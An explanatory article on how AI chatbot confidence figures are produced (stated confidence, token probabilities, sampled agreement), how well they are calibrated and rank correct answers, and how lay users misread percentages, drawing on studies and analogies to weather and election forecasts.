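# How lay users interpret numeric and color-coded AI confidence displays when making decisions

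## What does an AI confidence display show, and when would it help?

A confidence display is any part of an interface that shows the user how likely an AI answer is to be right, such as a percentage, a word like "high" or "low", a colored mark, or shading over doubtful passages. Designers have reason to add one to a chatbot because large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, produce wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Many of the people asking are lay users, with no training in statistics, AI or the subject of the decision. A good display would lead them to accept the right answers and question the wrong ones, while a poor one might only make them accept more or fewer answers overall.

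Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users and showed them a mock-up of a phone conversation in which a person asks a chatbot about a medication's side effects. One version displayed 85% under one reply and 30% under the next. Other versions used the labels "high" and "low", or a check mark and a warning symbol. Suppose 85% appears under a reply saying that the drug is unlikely to be causing the user's headaches. Several conditions must be met before that figure can improve what the user does next.

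### From the model's signal to the user's decision

The number behind a confidence display can come from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer (token-probability confidence), from a figure the model writes out itself (stated confidence), or from how often repeated answers to the question agree (sampled-consistency confidence). The number may have little to do with whether the answer is right, and it may change even when the answer stays the same. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before each answer when measuring its token probability. The average confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

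A designer then chooses how to show the number. A green mark or the word "high" makes 85% and 99% look alike. Even a faithful picture of the number can be misread. In an experiment with medical questions, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) showed the score as a bar whose red part grew longer as the model became less sure. Anyone who assumed that a longer red part meant more confidence would have misread the score.

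Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed took the confidence percentage as the chance that the reply was correct. Others took it as the share of the reply that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and one thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked. Several switched between meanings within a single interview. A person who thinks 85% of the reply is accurate will look for the errors in it, while a person who thinks the system has double-checked won't.

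A user who reads the confidence figure correctly still has to decide whether it is high enough to act on. That depends on the stakes. One 17-year-old interviewee said he would want 100% where his own health was concerned. The answer also depends on what else the user knows, and a lay user with a medical question may know very little.

The experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues covered this whole chain. Its 192 participants had university degrees and some familiarity with data analysis, so they were slightly better equipped than the lay user as defined here, but none worked in medicine. Each answered eight hard medical questions with help from an LLM that answered four of them correctly. People who saw a single confidence score for each reply got 61.7% of the questions right, and people who saw no score got 65.7%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers suspect that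 the scores were overconfident and that the questions were too hard for participants to check the LLM's replies. Either would explain the result, and the experiment's design doesn't distinguish between them.

### Calibration and discrimination

Signal quality is the easiest part of the chain to measure because measuring it requires no human participants. It has two aspects that people often confuse.

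Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy over many answers: of those marked 80%, about 80% are right. If a chatbot marks 100 answers 90% and only 70 of them are right, the gap is 20 points. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |confₘ − accₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, N is the total number of answers, confₘ is the average confidence in the group and accₘ is the share of its answers that are right. The chatbot above has a single group and an ECE of 0.20. If it gives another 100 answers marked 60%, and 60 of them are right, its ECE falls to 0.10, although the first 100 answers are as overconfident as before. An overconfident model and an underconfident one can also have the same ECE, as Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) point out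 in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

Discrimination is how well a confidence signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. A chatbot can be perfectly calibrated and still have no discrimination. If it marks every answer 70% and 70% of them are right, its ECE is zero, but the display doesn't help the user tell the right answers from the wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point with a constant score of 0.6. For the person with the headaches, a constant 70% would accurately describe how often the chatbot is right overall, but it wouldn't help them judge whether this reply is more likely to be right than the last one.

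The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than guessing. A display that always shows 70% scores 0.5 because ties count as half.

Confidence scores can also have perfect discrimination but poor calibration. If a chatbot marked its 70 right answers 65% and its 30 wrong answers 55%, its AUROC would be a perfect 1, but its ECE would be a poor 0.41. A user who had learned this pattern could sort the answers without a mistake. A newcomer who took the two middling percentages at face value would probably treat them alike. Discrimination therefore limits how much a display could help anyone, and calibration determines how much of that help a person can get without practice.

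Real signals fall well short of the limit. Yona and colleagues collected AUROC values from the literature on factual questions and found most between 0.70 and 0.85, largely for models that newer ones have since replaced. They also simulated a well-calibrated model that answers 25% of questions wrongly, with an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its errors down to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, that share is still about 28%, and it becomes negligible only from about 0.95. A green mark held to the same 5% standard would likewise be missing from many correct answers.

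An imperfect confidence signal can still be more accurate than a reader's unaided judgment. Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers and explanations from LLMs, with no number attached, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. For multiple-choice answers from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, readers' estimates had an AUROC of 0.59, while the model's token probabilities reached 0.75 on the same kind of question. The token probabilities therefore contained usable information that readers could not get from the text, which is the best argument for showing readers some confidence signal. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording of the explanation ("I am not sure", "I am sure") matched the model's confidence, readers' estimates improved in both calibration and discrimination.

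### Trust, reliance and the two errors

A better estimate does not by itself lead to a better decision. Studies of decisions measure reliance, which is how far a person's final decision follows the AI's answer. Trust is an attitude, which researchers mostly measure by asking people about it. Trust and reliance often go together, but *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that people also rely on systems they do not much trust, because doing so saves time or work. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not show whether people follow the AI at the right times.

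People's self-reports can change without their performance changing, and vice versa. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but their confidence in their own answers stayed about the same. Seeing an explanation afterwards raised their confidence but not their accuracy. Researchers relying on a survey question at the end of such a study would have credited the explanation with the improvement in accuracy.

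Over-reliance is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Agreement with the AI does not prove that it influenced the user. If the user already believed that the drug was not to blame, and the chatbot agrees, the final answer does not show whether the chatbot had any effect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore infers reliance only from cases in which the person's first answer differs from the AI's. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed make this possible by asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's.

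The base of each percentage also matters. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions in a game with two AI helpers. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to be helped, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. These figures are shares of different totals, so the larger one doesn't show that under-reliance was the bigger problem. Which error lost the teams more points also depends on how often each situation came up.

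### What an ideal reader would do

When the user and the AI disagree, an ideal reader takes whichever answer is more likely to be right, given the display and their own evidence. (This supposes that both mistakes cost the same. With a medication they may not: overlooking a serious side effect is worse than an unnecessary call to a pharmacist.)

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes a simpler rule: in theory, people should follow the AI when its confidence is high and their own judgment when it is low. But whether the AI's confidence is too low to follow depends on how likely the person is to be right. *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) raises the case where the AI's chance of being right is low and the person's is even lower. A lay user who rejects an answer marked 30% in favor of a hunch may well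 make a worse decision. The display shows only the AI's chance of being right, so users have to estimate their own from their sense of their competence, which Ma and colleagues point out is usually a poor guide.

Disagreement between the user and the AI is also evidence about whether the AI is right. Suppose an AI shows a well-calibrated 80% confidence in a yes-or-no answer, the user is right 70% of the time on such questions, and the user's mistakes are independent of the AI's. Only the AI is right in 0.80 × 0.30 = 24% of cases, and only the user is right in 0.20 × 0.70 = 14%. So when they disagree, the AI is right in 24 of 38 cases, or about 63% of the time. Following the AI is still the better choice, but by a much smaller margin than the display suggests. The 80% is still accurate as an average over all answers with that mark, including the many on which the user and the AI agree.

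Mistakes are rarely so independent, and when they aren't, the comparison can fail completely. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, consider a person who never believes a prediction less because the AI's confidence is higher. They prove that in some situations such a person cannot reach the best possible decisions even though the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated. The person may know things that the AI does not, such as how a patient looks today. Figures that are correct on average can then be out of order among the cases where the person feels fairly doubtful, so that a prediction marked 60% deserves more belief than one marked 80%, and the reader cannot tell this from the display. They propose adjusting the AI's figures to the person's own confidence, so that the chance of a prediction being right rises with both the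 AI's figure and the person's confidence. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that figures with this property can also make the best policy quicker to learn.

Even the ideal reader makes mistakes. If someone rightly accepts ten answers marked 80%, about two will be wrong, and a count made in hindsight will treat those as over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to the hindsight definition for a similar reason in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from one's own, and over-reliance as doing so more often than the ideal reader would. Most experiments report the hindsight count, which is easier to make. It is still useful for comparing displays, though even the best display shouldn't be expected to bring it to zero.

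### When a display changes accuracy

Whether a display raises accuracy comes down to simple bookkeeping. Sort the cases by who would have been right alone. In a share c of them, the person and the AI are both right. In a share a, the AI is right and the person is wrong. In a share b, the person is right and the AI is wrong. In the rest, both are wrong. Assume that the person ends up with one of these two answers. The choice then matters only in the cases counted by a and b. Write p for how often the person accepts the AI's answer where only the AI is right, and q for how often they accept it where only they themselves are right:

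accuracy = c + a·p + b·(1 − q)

A display does not alter the AI's answers or what the person thought beforehand, so a, b and c stay put. It can only change the two acceptance rates. Call the change in p Δa and the change in q Δb. Then:

change in accuracy = a·Δa − b·Δb

If a and b are both 0.10, a display that raises acceptance of the AI's answers by 10 percentage points in both situations leaves accuracy unchanged, because it gains 0.01 and loses 0.01. If acceptance instead rises by 10 points where the AI is right and falls by 10 points where it is wrong, accuracy rises by 2 points. The gain is small even though the display works exactly as its designer hoped, because only a fifth of cases are ones where either the person or the AI is right and the other is wrong, and the display changes one in ten of those decisions.

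When the AI is much more accurate than the person, a display can raise accuracy just by making people accept more of the AI's answers. If acceptance rises equally for all answers, the change in accuracy is that rise multiplied by the difference between the AI's accuracy and the person's. Zhang and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting deception, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. There, anything that raised acceptance by 10 percentage points for all answers would add 3.6 points of accuracy, even if it gave no information about which answers were right. Acceptance in that experiment did rise for both right and wrong AI answers. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a display helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, so the acceptance rates for the two have to be examined separately.

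The overall rate at which people accept AI answers is no better as evidence. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in 66.7% of cases and people who follow it in 66.7% of cases. Their final accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which answers they follow. Guo and colleagues measure this effect by comparing a person with an ideal reader who must accept the same proportion of AI answers. The gap between the two comes from the person accepting the wrong answers, and any remaining loss comes from accepting too many or too few.

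For lay users who know almost nothing about a subject, b is close to zero because they are seldom right where the AI is wrong. Learning to reject the AI's bad answers therefore gains them almost nothing. In multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants followed the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the AI was right in 39% of those same cases. Matching the wording to the model's confidence made people better at judging which answers were doubtful, but their own answers did not improve because they had no better answers to replace the doubtful ones.

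Such a user might still gain by consulting a third source, as the person with the headaches could by calling a pharmacist. The formula leaves this out because it allows only the user's first answer or the AI's. Several people interviewed by Warren and colleagues said they would use a confidence display to decide how much checking to do. Villavicencio and colleagues found slight evidence of this behavior. Participants who saw a single score reported using web search for about half of the questions the AI had got wrong and about four in ten of those it had got right. Without a score, the difference could have been due to chance. The extra searching on questions the AI had got wrong did not produce more correct answers.

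## How is the confidence figure produced?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which vitamin can weaken the effect of warfarin, a blood thinner, and the chatbot answers "Vitamin K". The answer happens to be right. A designer who wants to print a percentage beside it could arrive at 95%, 70% or 54% without changing the model or the answer, because each method of getting the number measures something different. (All the figures for this question are invented.)

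### Stated confidence

The easiest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. The software adds the request to the user's question, the model writes a number after its answer, and the software copies that number into the display. Kim and Kang, for example, prompted the model for its best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess was correct. For the warfarin question, the 95% that the user sees is the number the model wrote.

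The model produces "95" the way it produces any other word, by continuing the text so far. No step compares the number with how often the model has been right before. The method is popular for practical reasons. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) notes that it needs only the model's written output and adds little computation to each answer.

The confidence figures that models state tend to be too high and too round. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, describes an extreme case in which Gemma 4, a Google model, gave a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers to a set of ten-option exam questions. Fewer than half of those answers were right. A display that copied these figures would show the same number beside almost every answer.

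The confidence figure also changes for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is correct. Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves and had their models produce only the confidence figures. The models gave the standard form of a correct answer 11 points more, on average, than another accepted form of the same answer. They gave a correct answer only about 6 points more than a plausible wrong one. The correct answer got the lower figure in 22% of these correct-wrong pairs, and the two figures were equal in 46%.

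Commercial models' stated confidence is also poor at separating their correct answers from their wrong ones. On mathematics problems, *When Words Fall Short* (2026) reports that stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.584 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.638 for GPT-5 mini and 0.686 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A method the researchers trained on such problems reached 0.878, so it is possible to predict errors on them more accurately.

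### Token-probability confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. Token-probability confidence uses the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. For example, if the answer is "Vitamin K", and the model gave "Vitamin" a probability of 0.9 and then gave "K" a probability of 0.6 after "Vitamin", the probability of the whole answer is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

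Products shrink as answers get longer. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each multiply to 0.35, though the model was never in much doubt about any of them. Length-normalized likelihood corrects for this by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities:

confidence = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T)^(1/T) = exp((1/T) · Σₜ log pₜ)

Here pₜ is the probability of token t and T is the number of tokens. For "Vitamin K" it gives √0.54, or about 0.73.

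Both 0.54 and 0.73 measure how likely the model was to write these particular words, not how likely the answer is to be right. "Vitamin" gets 0.9 partly because the model could have begun with "It's" or a bare "K", and those replies could be just as correct. Only the 0.6 depends much on the fact in question, and averaging raises it to 0.73. Averaging can hide far more uncertainty in a full sentence. If nine tokens each have a probability of 0.99 and the one that names the drug has 0.3, the sentence scores 0.88.

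The P(True) method, which goes back to work by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022, gets around the problem of wording by asking a second question. The software shows the model the original question with "Vitamin K" as a proposed answer and asks whether it is true or false. It ignores what the model writes and uses the probability of the token "True". Some probability may go to other tokens, so a common version compares only the two that matter:

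P(True) = p(True) / (p(True) + p(False))

One way to produce the figure is to ask the model whether its answer is true, then divide the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If "True" has a probability of 0.60 and "False" 0.20, the result is 0.75. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) uses the same calculation with "1" and "0" as the two replies. The question takes little extra computation, but the model is rating its own answer, and if it learned a false claim in training, it will probably rate that claim as true.

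### The text in front of the answer

Token probabilities depend on the preceding text, which is why average confidence rose so sharply in Kim and Kang's experiment although the answers stayed the same. The scores didn't all rise together and keep the same order, so the rise could harm discrimination.

The experiment tested the five open models, whose files anyone can download, on four sets of short questions, giving 20 combinations. Each model generated its stated confidence once, along with its answer. The AUROC of token-probability confidence averaged 0.568 after the bare question, barely better than guessing, and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Stated confidence, which was the same in both cases, had an AUROC of 0.702. A researcher would therefore recommend stated confidence after testing with the bare question, but token probabilities after testing with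 the original prompt. The better method changed with the prompt in 13 of the 20 combinations. The evidence was clear for both prompts in eight of these, but chance could explain the change in the other five.

Most of the change came from the instruction. Stated confidence led by 0.153 when the prompt contained only the question, and trailed by 0.019 when it also included an instruction to give only a short guess. A likely reason is that a chat model without instructions tends to start a full sentence, which makes a short answer like "Vitamin K" improbable whether or not it is correct.

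The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but the shift also appeared in four larger ones. It nearly vanished with multiple-choice questions, where the same method always performed better. Kim and Kang did not test closed models, long answers or models that reason before answering, which are what most chatbot users now see. For short-answer systems, their result implies that designers should measure the probabilities, and set any cut-off, with the exact prompt the product uses.

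### Sampled-consistency confidence

Because the software picks tokens partly at random, a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Sampled-consistency confidence makes use of this. The software sends the question K times, takes the most common answer and reports its share:

confidence = (samples that give the most common answer) / K

If seven of ten samples answer "Vitamin K", the figure is 70%. The method needs only the model's text, but ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one. With ten samples, the figure also moves in steps of 10 points. If the model gives this answer 70% of the time in the long run, the standard error is about 14 points, so another ten samples could easily give 60% or 80%.

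The software must also decide which answers agree. Suppose four of the seven read "Vitamin K" and three read "K". A program that compares letters would find only four matching answers and report 40%. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues applied to chatbot errors in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), counts disagreement over meanings instead. As Lin and colleagues describe it, a language program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The calculation then runs over the groups:

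H = −Σ_g p_g · log p_g

Here p_g is the share of samples in group g. If the other three samples say "Vitamin E" twice and "Vitamin C" once, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and H is about 0.80. Counting "K" as a separate answer would have given 1.28. H is zero when all samples agree and rises with disagreement, and it isn't a percentage, so a designer would have to invert and rescale it before showing it to anyone. It also describes the spread of all the answers, including those the user never sees.

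A model can consistently give the same wrong answer, and taking more samples will not reveal the error. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed runs with 50 samples per question on four-option, graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples on 77% of the runs, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate. In a small check with 48 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 showed at least 80% agreement on 88% of them and was wrong on 36% of those.

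Some of this agreement had little to do with the content of the questions. When Ding shuffled the order of the options, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content as before for only 35% of questions. Asking another company's model is also an imperfect remedy, because different models can make the same mistake. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both missed 15 of the questions given to both, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those.

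Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but they can repeat the remaining ones each time they answer the same question. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each missed two of 77 questions on an official American law school entrance test. Each model gave the same wrong answers in all five samples, so a display based on agreement between samples would have shown 100% confidence beside each wrong answer.

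Disagreement can mislead as well. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example in which someone in a story moves a logbook and models are asked where another character would look for it. The researchers measured confidence with a variant of sampling that restarts the model partway through its reasoning. A model that gave a short, wrong answer scored 1.000, while one that reasoned at length and answered correctly scored 0.535.

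### Which method ranks answers best?

The warfarin answer now has five possible percentages.

| Method | Figure for "Vitamin K" | What the software needs | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 95% | The model's text | One answer |
| P(True) | 75% | Token probabilities | One answer and a short follow-up |
| Length-normalized likelihood | 73% | Token probabilities | One answer |
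| Sampled consistency, ten samples | 70% | The model's text | Ten answers |
| Product of token probabilities | 54% | Token probabilities | One answer |

On a traffic-light display with green from 90% and red below 60%, this one answer could appear in any of the three colors.

Early comparisons conflicted on which method was better. Kim and Kang report that Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that agreement among samples was better than stated confidence. Both comparisons predate the spread of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering.

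Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, repeated the comparison with three open reasoning models and 17 sets of questions. With several samples, they averaged the stated confidence over those that gave the most common answer. They also tried a combined score, the plain average of that figure and the agreement. For "Vitamin K", if the stated figure averages 95%, the combined score would be (0.95 + 0.70) / 2, or about 83%. The AUROC values were:

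| Signal | Mathematics | Other science and technical subjects | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, one sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated, eight samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, two samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, eight samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, two samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

A single stated confidence figure did better than agreement between two samples. Agreement among eight samples outperformed the single figure but required eight times as many samples, and averaging eight stated figures was better still. Combining agreement and stated confidence from just two samples beat either signal from eight. Agreement between two answers and a single stated figure each provide limited information, but the two signals overlap little when there are few samples.

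Longer reasoning seems to partly explain why agreement did worse here than in the older work. A reasoning model can consider and discard several answers within one run, which leaves less disagreement between runs. When Del and colleagues had one of the models reason only briefly, agreement became a clearly better signal.

The averages hide weaker results on subjects that matter to lay users. On law questions, a single stated figure had an AUROC of 0.574, compared with 0.668 for agreement among eight samples. On health questions, the stated figure had an AUROC of 0.699. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, which made agreement easy to count, so the results give little evidence about replies several paragraphs long.

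The ranking of the methods is less certain in Ding's comparison. GPT-4.1 mini answered 50 of the science questions, and the rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). With so few questions, these differences could be due to chance. The software could extract a stated confidence figure for only 39 of the 50. No method performs best across models and subjects, but Del and colleagues' results strongly support combining two of them.

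### What stated confidence tracks

Kumaran tested whether a model's stated confidence is an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. In his experiment, a model answered a question and then, in a separate step, rated its confidence. Later it was shown its answer again and had to choose between giving it to a fictitious user and replying "I don't know". The model was not told about this choice until after it had rated its confidence. Kumaran then calculated how well the rating separated right answers from wrong ones, and how well it separated the answers the model chose to give from those it replaced with "I don't know".

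Four models (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) answered two sets of multiple-choice questions without extended reasoning and stated their confidence in their answers. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68 when given as a number and 0.53 to 0.65 when given on a ten-step labeled scale. The token probabilities of the chosen option did better, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80.

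Stated confidence predicted whether the model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. On the labeled scale, the AUROC was 0.05 to 0.26 higher for standing by the answer than for correctness. For token probabilities, the difference was close to zero or negative in seven of eight cases. Four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen 3 with reasoning switched on) showed the same pattern for stated confidence in 15 of 16 cases. Across all eight models, the difference averaged 0.16.

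Stated confidence would predict withdrawals somewhat better than errors even if it were purely an estimate of being right. If the model withdraws every answer whose confidence falls below some level, confidence will predict withdrawals almost perfectly and errors less well. Kumaran therefore removed from stated confidence whatever the token probabilities could account for. In the four models without extended reasoning, what remained of the labeled ratings still predicted the model's choice to keep or withdraw an answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but separated right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing, at 0.49. In Gemma 4, a simple classifier using the model's internal activity just after the answer predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only about 0.66.

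This argument depends on token probabilities capturing nearly all the information that stated confidence contains about whether an answer is right. That is plausible when the answer is a single option letter, but less so for reasoning models, where stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did in four of the seven cases that allowed a comparison. Such a model has usually settled on an answer in its working before it writes the answer out, so the probability of the final token is close to 1 whether or not the working was sound. In the experiment, stated confidence did better than guessing at spotting errors, so it carries some information about correctness. But the experiment also suggests that the 95% beside "Vitamin K" is partly a measure of how firmly the model would stick to that answer.

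### What commercial systems expose

A designer can only use the signals the model's provider makes available, and providers of the leading closed models now offer fewer of them. In July, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) introduced token probabilities for Google's Gemini models and suggested accepting a classification only when its probability is above a level such as 90%. Newer Gemini models no longer return these probabilities. When the developer J_Kvt asked on Google's forum whether this was a bug (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*), the reply was that the 3.X models behave this way by design.

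At OpenAI, access to token probabilities has depended on whether the model reasons. A developers' forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message for the GPT-5 series stating that reasoning models do not support them. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer got token probabilities from those two models with reasoning switched off, but lost them again when asking for output in a fixed format. OpenAI does not let users switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so if the same rule applies, neither model provides token probabilities.

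Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a service that lets software written for OpenAI's models run on Claude. The service ignores requests for token probabilities and returns one answer per request, so a developer who wants ten samples has to send the question ten times.

The realistic choices for a product built on one of these models are usually a stated figure, repeated sampling or a mixture of the two. Open models still allow every method, since whoever runs the model can read its probabilities directly. Calibration also varies between models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting, 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. If a company switched from GPT-5 to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to save money, the display could look the same while the calibration error of its percentages became about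 five times as large.

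## What do people think a percentage means?

A user who sees only "85%" has to guess what it is 85% of, whichever method produced the figure. If the system is calibrated, about 85% of all the replies marked 85% are right. That describes a large group of replies, which statisticians call a reference class, but the user is looking at a single reply. When a percentage is shown without its reference class, people fill in their own.

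Two people can easily understand a percentage differently without noticing. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) describes a psychiatrist who used to tell patients that the antidepressant Prozac gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one. Many patients thought he meant that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. He found this out only after he changed his wording to "out of every ten people" and noticed that patients seemed less anxious.

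### A 30% chance of rain

Weather forecasts are probably the most familiar percentages about a single event, and even experts find them hard to explain. In GBH's *Pop quiz: 20 percent chance of rain. Do you need an umbrella?* (2014), the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg imagines 1,000 past days with similar weather, 200 of them followed by a day with rain, which would justify a 20% forecast. But he says that what such a forecast means is a very difficult question that people have long argued about.

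In the fall of 2002, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked 750 pedestrians in five cities what the forecast "There is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Each person picked the best and the worst of three readings: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last one, that at least a trace of rain will fall the next day in three out of ten cases with weather like today's.

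| City | People surveyed | Rain percentages in the mass media | Most popular reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 103 | Since 1965 | Days |
| Amsterdam | 117 | Since 1975 | Time |
| Berlin | 219 | Since the late 1980s | Time |
| Milan | 203 | On the internet only | Time |
| Athens | 108 | None | Time |

About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose "days", about a quarter chose "time" and a few chose "region". In the European cities only a fifth to a third chose "days", and people there most often picked it as the worst reading. When people explained the forecast in their own words, some gave reference classes that the researchers had not offered. Several in New York and Berlin took it to mean that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. A woman in Berlin thought it meant that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

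People learned little from years of seeing such forecasts. Those who had seen rain percentages for more of their lives chose "days" somewhat more often, but the correlation was only 0.2, and respondents in Amsterdam did not match New York's result despite 27 years of exposure. Some official explanations added to the confusion. The Dutch weather service described the percentage on its website as the meteorologist's degree of certainty, but then listed how much of the country would get wet at each level.

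The survey may overstate the confusion, because "rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow" is an oddly worded option. In 1980, Murphy and colleagues offered longer and more careful options to 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, and only 3% chose the time reading and 3% the area reading. Most of the 79 were college students, however. *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy*, a journalist's account of a later American study, reports both misreadings among 450 students. Susan Joslyn, the psychologist who led that study, estimated that about half of people know the standard meaning.

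The time and region readings are seriously wrong because they imply that it will certainly rain and leave open only for how long or where. Yet this error hardly affected what people said they would do. Those who chose "days" said they would take an umbrella on an hour's errand once the chance of rain reached 55.9% on average, compared with 53.5% for "time" and 50.6% for "region". People may have learned from experience which forecasts call for an umbrella without learning what the number means, but someone new to a chatbot's confidence figures has no such experience.

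### Chance of winning and share of the vote

In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) tested how people interpret a candidate's chance of winning, which is easy to confuse with the candidate's expected share of the vote. In their example, a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote had an 87% chance of winning. Elections are also too rare for people to learn from experience how much to trust a forecast.

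In one study, 4,151 Americans saw a made-up Senate race with a candidate's projected vote share, chance of winning, or both. People who saw a 55% vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, on average. People who saw the equivalent 87% chance of winning expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide. Among those who saw only a chance of winning, 8.6% gave that same number, to within a percentage point, as the share of the vote they expected.

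A larger group, 38% of all participants, gave the same number for the vote share and the likelihood of winning. Some of them may not have been confused, since 17% of participants answered 50 to both questions and some of the races really were that close. But participants who had just read that a candidate had an 87% chance of winning put that likelihood at only 69.9%, on average. Some may have deliberately discounted the forecast because many forecasters had been far too sure of a Clinton victory in 2016.

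A second experiment shows that a percentage can change behavior without any such mix-up. Westwood and colleagues had 1,171 people play a voting game with real stakes. Players started with $15, won or lost $2 depending on whether their team won the round, and could pay $1 to vote, which improved their team's chances. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw both the expected vote share and the chance of winning. Voting fell by 3.4% when the chance of winning was 20 points away from even odds, and by 6.9% when it was 40 points away. Changes in the vote share had no detectable effect. The result held when the researchers left out players who had misremembered the figures.

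### Four readings of a chatbot's 85%

Two of the interpretations that Warren and colleagues heard in their interviews differ in the way that a candidate's chance of winning differs from their vote share. "There is an 85% chance that this reply is right" is like the chance of winning, and "85% of this reply is right" is like the vote share. Someone who believes the second assumes that the reply is mostly right, just as the people who expected rain for 30% of the day assumed that it would rain.

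When a reply is long, users can reasonably read a percentage as the share of its claims that are right. A reply about a blood pressure drug, for example, may give a starting dose, a maintenance dose and a maximum, and get only one of them wrong. The percentage could also mean the chance that the whole reply is right, so the designer has to choose one meaning before users can read it correctly.

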